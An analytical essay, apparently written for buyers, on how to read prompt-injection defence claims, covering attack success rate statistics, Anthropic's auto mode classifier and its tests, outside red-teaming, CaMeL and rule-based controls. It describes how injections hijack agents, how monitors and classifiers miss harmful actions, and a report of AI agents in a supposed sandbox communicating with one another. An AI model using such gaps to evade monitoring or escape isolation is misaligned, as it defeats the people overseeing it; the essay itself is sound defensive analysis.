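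AI attackers are also limited because developers train them to refuse harmful requests. If the attacking model declines to write an attack, the refusal may count as a success for the defender. Jain and colleagues therefore describe their benchmark as a complement to human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran supports this, because people succeeded in scenarios where the automated search had failed.

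Ma and colleagues deliberately kept people out of AutoDojo, on the grounds that tests involving them are hard to repeat and do not scale. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare many defences with little effort. A company that gets a low attack success rate from such a benchmark should still have skilled people attack the product before concluding that the product is strong.

### Scoring mistakes

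An attack scored as a failure may have succeeded if the scoring rule missed the leak. Jain and colleagues' main scoring rules, which mostly examined particular parts of each answer, recorded 108 successes in the 945 contests. When the researchers searched every answer in full for protected information, the number rose to 152. In one scenario, a compliance assistant had to keep the details of a supplier's assessment confidential. The main rule recorded no successes against any defender, but the full search found 11 in 15 contests against Opus and 12 in 15 against Gemini.

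The main rules ignored protected text that appeared close to a refusal, so they could miss cases where a model quoted the text while declining to reveal it. Some of the extra successes were not real leaks, because the model only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. The rules also counted some failed attacks as successes. In a code-review scenario, approving a faulty program counted as a success even if the attacker had already repaired it. With both corrections, the total was 141. Jain and colleagues say that, for these reasons, they do not treat a count of zero as the limit of what an attacker could achieve.

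Many studies use an AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand and found 98 correct. A 2% error rate doesn't affect the contrast between 4% and 86% for PISanitizer, but it could account for all of the 1% recorded for Attention Tracker, the defence with the lowest ASR in the study. Attention Tracker also blocked so much harmless text that the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 15%.

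Reading failed attempts can also show why they failed. A failure is evidence about the guardrail if the guardrail blocked the message, but not if the agent crashed, ran out of time or misspelled a tool's name. In those cases, a slightly different message might succeed.

### Two defences and their developers' claims

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* begins by comparing seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B. The highest attack success rate against each defence, averaged over the seven, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for six adaptive attacks.

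Part of this gap comes from the choice of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen mainly because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. PIGuard's results are more informative because each can be compared with the undefended model on the same cases. PIGuard reduced the average ASR from 33% to 3% for the static attacks, but for the adaptive attacks the average was 32% without PIGuard and 34% with it.

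The researchers then tested their own defence, RETA, which trains the model to reason before each action about whether the action follows from the user's request. Another model generates the training attacks and is rewarded both for succeeding and for finding new strategies. With RETA, the six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 32% and 14% for the undefended models.

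The worst result matters more than the average. On Qwen3-4B, the most effective attack against RETA succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%), compared with 57.5% on the undefended model. RETA reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks by only about one percentage point. This counts as evidence of protection because the attack worked without the defence and the researchers had tried five others.

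The evidence is also limited. Both models were small, and all six attacks were automated methods that learned from results. None was designed to exploit RETA's reasoning step, although the attacker in the paper's threat model has full technical knowledge. Such an attack might start with a weakness the researchers saw in some of the remaining failures, where the model stated that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

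Dhouib and colleagues had less evidence about adaptive attacks and claimed less. They tried to attack RAISED with PISmith, a published tool that trains an attacking model through reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defence they tested, the reward never rose above zero, so the attacking model had nothing to learn from.

The researchers left the PISmith runs out of their results and called the matter an open question, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". This was the right decision, although they could have reported that their defence had withstood a leading adaptive attack. An attack that fails in most combinations cannot distinguish a strong defence from a weak one. PISmith has found successful injections in other studies, so it may have failed here because of the set-up or the budget.

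The remaining claim is narrower and concerns static attacks. It is supported by attack success rates without the defence, three training runs, and measurements of how well the models still did their work. A buyer can rely on it for attackers who copy known injections, but would have to commission a new test for attackers who can practise on the product.

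## What does a reported attack success rate of zero mean?

A reported attack success rate (ASR) of zero means that every attack in the test failed. The true rate for similar attacks may still be above zero, and a different kind of attack may succeed often. Anthropic reported an ASR of zero on 7 August 2026, as part of its case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code, its programming agent. The company described its tests in enough detail for outsiders to work out what the result supports.

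### How auto mode works

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic concludes that many people approve individual commands by reflex. Most of the commands were probably harmless, as the company acknowledges, so the 97% alone does not show how often users miss a dangerous one.

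In auto mode, the classifier that stands in for the user is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward allowing a bad action. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages so that instructions planted there do not reach the classifier.

The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first check alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%. Adding the second check lowered the rate to 0.4%.

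A separate probe scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions. If the probe flags something as suspicious, it adds a warning to the text before the agent's model receives it. To succeed, an injection has to hijack the model despite any warning and then get it to request an action that the classifier allows. An ASR for auto mode therefore measures the model, the probe and the classifier together.

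### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had never seen. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible action that would have harmed a real user, such as sending out private data or making a fraudulent payment. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times on each of three models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded.

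Because this was a held-out test, Anthropic could not have tuned auto mode to the attacks. But the test was still static, because the attacks were not adapted to the systems being tested. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the published results, and then used them on the newer models. Jain and colleagues found that attacks that beat one model usually fail against another.

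The result is even weaker evidence about how much auto mode contributed. With permission checks turned off, the same attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. With auto mode on, there were none. If auto mode made no difference, both successes would still fall in the runs without it one time in four by chance.

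Anthropic writes that the results "should be viewed as a measurement of the underlying model" because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and did not test the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

The same attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) against Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, when it ran the model GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. In Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, 42 attempts succeeded (5.83%). The Claude models did better overall, but the test gives clearer evidence that OpenAI's reviewer stops attacks than that Anthropic's does. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

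### How high the true rate could be

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no successes in 720 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.42%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

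However, the attempts were probably not independent. The ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack on the same task and differ mainly because the model's output is partly random. If all ten runs always had the same result, the test would amount to only 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4.1%. Adding up the attempts on all three models would not help, because each model was tested on the same 72 scenarios.

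The truth is somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, gives some idea of how often repeats agree. In one browser test with the injection safeguards off, each of 110 scenarios ran ten times, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Those successes fell in ten scenarios, compared with about 26 if the attempts had been independent and three if repeats had agreed completely.

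Statisticians allow for partial agreement between repeats by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ measures how closely the repeats agree, from 0 (independent) to 1 (complete agreement). With ten repeats and a ρ of 0.5, the 720 attempts count as about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%.

All these bounds hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs produced the 72 scenarios by optimising attacks against one older model. Running each one a thousand times would measure the success rate on those scenarios more precisely, but would give no information about attacks devised in another way.

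### When the attacker can try again

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At an ASR of 1% per attempt, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts. At 0.42%, the highest rate consistent with 720 independent failures, it is still 34%.

The formula overstates the risk when repeated attempts tend to have the same result. If a message fails for a reason that does not change, sending it again won't help, and the attacker has to write a different one. VentureBeat reports an example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 86% after ten and practically 100% after 200. In some scenarios,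 every attempt apparently failed.

A reader who saw only the 17.8% first-attempt success rate without safeguards would have badly underestimated the risk from a persistent attacker. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts, but only to 57.1%, more than three times as high.

### People, Apollo Research and the classifier's misses

Anthropic also tested whether auto mode catches more dangerous commands than users do. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were part of an evaluation but not what it was about.

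The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

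This is good evidence that auto mode works better than habitual clicking. The size of the gap may not carry over to real work, because the testers had no projects of their own at stake. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands each side rejected, although the earlier false positive rate of 0.4% makes it unlikely that auto mode did better by blocking indiscriminately. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is a better solution than constant approval requests but points out that it still missed 11%. Nobody had designed the commands to deceive the classifier, as an attacker would.

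Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

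The safety organisation Apollo Research measured how often the classifier allows a harmful action once an agent attempts one. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether the destination of an upload is public or private. Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks it had kept from Anthropic.

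Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks, so the results on the held-out set are more informative. On that set, the repaired classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate there had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to just under 8%. The repair therefore seems to have helped against new attacks too. But Apollo had not adapted the held-out attacks to the repaired classifier, and an attacker who did so might find new gaps.

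Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot's methods and lessons but gives no rates. One lesson concerns what counts as a user's authorisation, which had already caused Anthropic trouble. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user.

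A miss rate of 7% is compatible with no successes in 720 attempts because Apollo's test started from an agent that was already doing something harmful, while Trajectory Labs started from planted text, which the models almost always ignored. If a model follows 0.09% of injections and the classifier misses 7% of the resulting actions, about one attempt in 16,000 will succeed. If an attacker finds injections that the model follows half the time, the same classifier will let 3.5% of attempts through. The attacker could probably raise that rate further by choosing actions that look harmless.

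### A successful attack from outside the test

Anthropic employees had made strong claims for auto mode. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying in July, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The day after the August announcement, Willison wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger later tried an attack that was not in the Trajectory Labs test against Opus 5 in auto mode, and reported 60 to 80% success on a handful of runs. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts for different versions of the attack as three, three and four successes, each in five runs.

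Five runs cannot establish a precise rate, and Rehberger said his results were representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. The standard 95% interval for four successes in five runs is about 28% to 99%. Even 28% is far above the 4.1% upper bound from the Trajectory Labs test. A few successes are enough to show that a working attack exists, which hundreds of failures cannot rule out.

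Both results can be true because they concern different attacks. The 4.1% applies to attacks like the 72 in the test, which were all indirect prompt injections. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker. A larger test of the same type would probably have missed Rehberger's attack too.

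Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". The August article had been less blunt, but it stated that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Rehberger thinks this response and the advertised 0.00% send mixed messages. Crosley considers the response honest but argues that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Anthropic explained where the attacks came from, so a careful reader could have seen the limits of the test. But the article presented the zero under the heading "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk", and the test provided almost no evidence for that claim.

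Claude Code has also changed since Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205. Crosley reports that version 2.1.257, released on 1 September, stopped auto mode from automatically approving several kinds of action, though the release notes do not claim that this would have prevented Rehberger's attack.

### Prompt injection in system cards

The September system card for Fable 5.1 shows how much a developer's choice of test can change the result. Its coding and screen-control tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Its browser test used fixed attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7.

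| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Injection safeguards | ASR by attempt | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | Probe | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Probe | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Screen control | 200 | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
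| Screen control | 200 | Probe | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser | 10 | Full auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic could have truthfully described this model as having an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% or 57%. In the screen-control test, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, but they were in different scenarios, so the ASR by goal was 14%.

The zero attack success rate in the browser tests is better evidence that auto mode works than the zero from August. Attacks succeeded in ten scenarios without safeguards, so auto mode had attacks to stop. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.27% if the 1,100 attempts were independent, and 2.7% if repeated attempts always have the same result. Both bounds apply only to attacks of the kind tested.

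Anthropic warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", so it also uses Shade. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, since real attackers do not know the exact task in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. But Shade did not train against Fable 5.1 itself, so in that respect the test is easier than a fully adaptive attack would be.

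In the coding tests that produced the 12.80%, Anthropic turned on the probe but not the classifier that reviews actions. The classifier might have stopped many of the remaining attacks, so the 12.80% is not an estimate for auto mode either. A buyer would most want an ASR for injections adapted to the complete auto mode, but neither the August article nor the September card gives one.

In the stronger coding test, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. Every successful attack came through the older Opus 4.8, to which Fable 5.1's classifiers hand some requests, such as those that look like hacking. The zero may mean that Fable 5.1 resists attacks well, but the classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the rest were not a random sample. It also makes no difference to users which model an attack came through,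 because they get whichever model answers.

Attack success rates of zero have not always lasted when the attacker improved. VentureBeat reports that in February, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, even without safeguards. In September, the stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in each of 40 coding scenarios against the newer Opus 5, with or without the probe. The models were different, and the scenarios may have been too, but the February result was a poor guide to how a better attacker would do against Anthropic's next models.

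The card compares Fable 5.1 with other companies' models on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks from public contests. With injection safeguards off, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% chance of being successfully attacked within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

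Gemini's 9.2% and the 5.83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Trajectory Labs test measure different things. The OpenAI figure is the success rate per attempt with Auto-review on. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts would be 59%. The real figure would probably be lower, because repeated attempts tend to have the same result. The two tests also used different attacks. Before comparing a rate from OpenAI's or Google's own system card with Anthropic's, a buyer needs to check how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacks adapted to the model, and which safeguards were on.

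Even results for the same model on the same benchmark can change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, citing the July system card. The September card gives 4.8%. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and began testing with the classifiers that hand requests to older models. The Decoder's headline was based on a different result, which was zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In the September browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of 110 scenarios with safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

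## For which safeguards does correct installation come close to proving protection?

Correct installation comes close to proving protection when a safeguard enforces a fixed rule in ordinary code, the rule covers the harm in question, and attackers cannot bypass it. One example is denying an e-mail assistant permission to send mail outside the company. This kind of safeguard is called a deterministic control because the same request always gets the same result. A correctly installed classifier can still misclassify a cleverly worded message, but a deterministic control does not depend on wording. It fails mainly when someone bypasses it, configures it wrongly or specifies the wrong rule, so checking the configuration and every possible route around it provides most of the proof that it works.

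### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The rule names the harm.
2. Every route to the harm passes through the rule.
3. The code that enforces the rule is correct.
4. The attacker cannot change the rule.

If all four are true, the harm cannot happen even if an attacker controls the model completely, so testers do not need to find the best possible attack.

In 1972, as *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) recounts, Anderson set out the requirements for a reference monitor, a component that approves or denies requests for access. Every request must pass through it, it must be tamperproof, and its designers must be able to show that it is correct. Meeting these requirements doesn't show that the monitor applies the right rule, which is often the hardest part to establish for an AI agent.

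Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved a version of the argument using software that checks every step. In Dongol's model, a monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. An injection can then leak only what the task itself could have revealed to the attacker. The theorem covers only injections that trigger a single tool call. It also covers only leaks, so it would not rule out a fraudulent change of bank details that revealed nothing to the attacker. The proof rests on seven assumptions about the deployment, such as that the model can reach its tools only through the monitor. Plumbing tests can check several of these assumptions, and a pass supplies a premise that the proof needs.

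Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tried this approach on two small open models. They planted instructions in the material for 13 tasks and had separate code check every tool call the model proposed. The strictest version of the code allowed only the calls that the user's task needed. With this version in place, the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed the attacker's call in 84% of 156 attempts, but only 7.7% of the attempts, or 12, succeeded. All of the successes came on one task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the agent had permission to write. An even split of the attempts would give 12 per task, so the attacker apparently succeeded every time on that task. Deterministic controls often fail only where the rule has a gap, but fail there every time.

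In the same experiment, a detector based on the model itself, combined with markers around untrusted text, stopped every attack on the larger model. That score is better, but the attacks were static, and an adaptive attacker could look for wording the detector misses. Rewording the injection would not help against the strict rule, because the code checks the requested action, not the text that prompted it.

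### The premises applied to the e-mail assistant

Suppose the company forbids its assistant to send mail to outside addresses because it worries about contracts leaking.

The rule covers only one harm, e-mailing a contract to an outsider. It would not stop a change to a supplier's bank details, which requires no outgoing mail, or a summary that presents a fraudulent invoice as urgent. A rule can also describe a harm slightly wrongly. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) considers injections that make an agent pay a bill. A list of approved accounts stops payments to the attacker's account, but an injection could still get the agent to pay a listed company twice.

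Approval rules have a similar problem. Suppose the assistant may send an outside message once an employee has approved it. Dongol shows that if the approval only unlocks the sending tool, an injected message can use up the approval before the approved reply goes out. A test that no mail leaves without approval would still pass. Approving the exact message fixes this. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which only one component can send mail, and it first checks that the request matches the approved one. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the component blocks the message.

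A contract can also leave by routes other than outgoing mail. The assistant might invite an outsider to a meeting and attach the file, or share a link to it. In Dongol's simplest example, an agent that summarises e-mail can also fetch web pages, and an injection gets it to request a page on the attacker's site with the user's account number in the address. As with the file edits that skipped Claude Code's classifier, the tester has to list and try every tool that could do the harm. For an assistant with a dozen fixed tools, this takes an afternoon. If the assistant can write and run its own scripts, nobody can complete the list, so the company has to enforce the rule at the boundary of the machine or network.

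The enforcing code can have faults that a short suite would miss. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 variants of their attacks, which used tricks such as adding an outsider to a list of recipients or choosing an address that resembles a permitted one. They counted how many variants each version of the code would let through:

| What the code checks | Variants let through, of 33 |
|---|---|
| Only which tool the agent calls | 27 |
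| The tool and its arguments, with simple checks | 18 |
| The tool and its arguments, with careful checks | 6 |
| Whether the user's task needs this exact call | 1 |

The simple and careful checks looked equally good with the real models. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 21% of the time with the simple checks and 22% with the careful ones, because nobody was varying the form of the arguments. In a simulation with an attacker who did vary it, the success rates within 25 attempts were 85% with the simple checks and 31% with the careful ones. Both versions would pass a test suite that tries only one ordinary outside address. Even a deterministic control therefore needs some adversarial testing, but less than a classifier does, because the tester can read the code and a corrected check will give the same answer every time.

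The premise that the attacker cannot change the rule is easy to overlook. If the company relaxes its rule to allow mail to known contacts, and the assistant adds new correspondents to the address book, an attacker can join the list by sending a message. Dongol similarly warns that a calendar is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes an injection in a source file that makes an agent change one of its own settings, then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have denied. The company should store the rule where the assistant has no permission to write, and its test suite should include an attempt to change the rule.

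### How CaMeL works

An assistant that could never write to a supplier would be of little use to an accounts department. In 2025, Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, an attempt to allow such actions while keeping ordinary code in control. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to split an assistant into two models, only one of which reads untrusted text.

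Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the signed contract to the address in the last e-mail from a supplier, Northgate. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A privileged model receives the employee's request, but none of the company's mail. It writes a short program for the task, shown below in simplified form.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
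3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policy for that tool, which examines the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

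```
mail     = latest_email(sender = "Northgate")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact address", mail)
contract = find_file("signed contract")
send_email(to = address, attachment = contract)
```

An instruction planted in Northgate's e-mail cannot add a step to this program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the e-mail. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that his own design had no defense against this. CaMeL tags the address as coming from an e-mail. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee to approve it.

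*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting guarantee. The agent makes only tool calls that appear in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs, but cannot add a branch. The policies then limit what data each call may use.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimated how often fixing the plan in advance would be enough to stop an attack. They examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. In 97, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so a fixed plan should be enough. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, so protection had to come from elsewhere, such as the policies.

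### What CaMeL leaves out

CaMeL controls actions, and its developers explicitly exclude harm done by text alone, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). If an employee asks for a summary of their email, an injection can still make the summary misleading.

An attacker may also do enough damage without changing the plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so its plans had to allow for many possible situations and averaged about 40 branches. The researchers found that a fake cookie notice could steer the agent down a permitted branch to a malicious site. They had left out CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

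The plan can even give the attacker control. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that the privileged model sometimes responded with a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, using any of several tools. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

The interpreter has faults as well. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways that private information could leak through it indirectly. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter does not tag a variable when a private value causes the program to skip changing that variable, so the unchanged variable can reveal something about the private value. These faults are in the code that enforces the policies, so the right policies and complete routing would not prevent the leaks.

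Connecting several protected agents can also undo the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its instructions to the third agent, which treated the whole text as a trusted request. An instruction planted in the database then made the third agent e-mail the applicants' data to an outsider. Testing each agent on its own would not have revealed this problem. On the researchers' benchmark, such attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. Keeping instructions and untrusted data separate when agents communicate lowered the rate to 0.0%.

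### What CaMeL costs

Aljumaily and colleagues cite the original results, in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. Later tests found a much larger drop in task completion. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on GPT-4.1 with its policies on and nobody available to approve blocked actions. The attack success rate, counted over injection cases, fell from 47.0% to 0.2%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 82.7% to 38.0%.

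Most of the loss seems to come from the policies. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with the policies off, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with another. With the policies on, it succeeded in 18 with each model.

If a user approved the legitimate actions, some of these tasks would succeed, but the protection would then depend on the user's attention. CaMeL's developers warn about this, and the people in Anthropic's test approved most of the dangerous commands.

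### Nine configurations and three secrets

An experiment from April 2026 seems to show the advantage of deterministic controls clearly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an authentication token, in a model's standing instructions. A second model tried to extract them, sending ten messages at a time and revising its approach after each round. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off. The researchers tested nine configurations across more than 20,000 attacks.

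| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Complete leak in round 9 |
| Screening of inputs, by fixed patterns and a model | Near-complete leak in round 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | Near-complete leak in round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Near-complete leak in round 84 |
| Ranking the instructions above the user's text | Near-complete leak in round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | Near-complete leak in round 277 |
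| The five defences above, combined | Only fragments leaked in 500 rounds |
| Output filter | No leak in 500 rounds |
| Output filter and all five others | No leak in 500 rounds |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That figure apparently counts only the three runs that used the filter alone, out of six runs of 5,000 attacks each. They also report that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, and they conclude that application code must enforce security boundaries.

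This conclusion is reasonable, but the count of zero leaks is weaker evidence for it than the number of attacks suggests. The scoring software counted a leak when a reply contained one of the secrets, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The filter checked for much the same things, so it had already blocked almost any reply that would have counted. If the model had encoded or paraphrased a secret, both the filter and the scoring could have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also used the scores to decide which messages to develop, so it had little reason to pursue such leaks. The 15,000 attacks were therefore mostly a plumbing test, and they are good evidence that the filter was connected and that the program acted on its output.

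Input screening was the first defence to break, even though part of it was deterministic. Its fixed patterns described ways of asking for a secret, which are endless, whereas the output filter had a short list of things to protect. For a control written in ordinary code to be reliable, its rule has to describe the harm or something the harm cannot happen without.

That kind of rule suited the task unusually well. The company with the e-mail assistant could use the same filter to protect an access code, but it could not list every sentence in its contracts that an outsider should not read. A filter on replies also would not stop a change to bank details. Even for the access code, Deep and colleagues recommend a simpler control. They would keep the code out of the model's instructions and let a separate program use it, so that the model never receives the code and cannot reveal it in any encoding.

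Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools. The combined defences without the filter did better than the headline suggests, since only 23 of 5,000 attacks got anything out of the model and none extracted a secret.

### Where rules run out

Critics of deterministic controls can object that useful agents need permissions whose safe and harmful uses no rule can separate. When a supplier changes banks, the new account number may arrive by e-mail, as a fraudulent one would. A rule that treats both the same way either stops the accounts department from doing its job or leaves it unprotected. Garby and colleagues met this problem with their own agent, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The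 same case appears among CaMeL's original failures, and CaMeL's developers consider it outside their threat model.

Kairos, a system built by Hempel and colleagues, releases an action at once if a rule clearly permits it and passes uncertain cases to another model. On AgentDojo, it completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, with an attack success rate of 2.7%. When the researchers had it rely on rules alone and refuse every uncertain case, it completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, and the attack success rate did not change measurably.

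That favourable trade-off was measured against static attacks. Against AutoDojo's adaptive injections, the attack success rate was 8.8%. The successful attacks exploited requests that left decisions to a document, a weakness that Ma and colleagues had also found in other defences. A company that buys such a system needs plumbing tests for the rules and adaptive attacks to test the model that judges the remaining cases.

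Another objection is that rules omit harms nobody foresaw. Listing the permitted actions helps, because the code then refuses any action nobody thought of. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes roughly this approach. It covers a paper by 11 researchers whose designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The list does not help when a permitted action has harmful content, like the false report in Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment. The company can narrow the list until the remaining actions could do little damage, but someone has to judge what counts as little damage, and no test of the code can check that judgement.

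A system described as isolated may also not be. Hempel and colleagues run agents inside a virtual machine and assume that the channels they monitor are the only ways out. Their benchmark tests used simulated tools with no real boundary, so the 2.7% is evidence about the rules and the judging model, not the isolation. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents running in supposed isolation had been communicating with one another. Before relying on a sandbox, the company with the e-mail assistant should have someone run programs inside it and try to get data out every way they can find, including through channels the design doesn't list.

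## How can a buyer match a safeguard claim to the evidence behind it?

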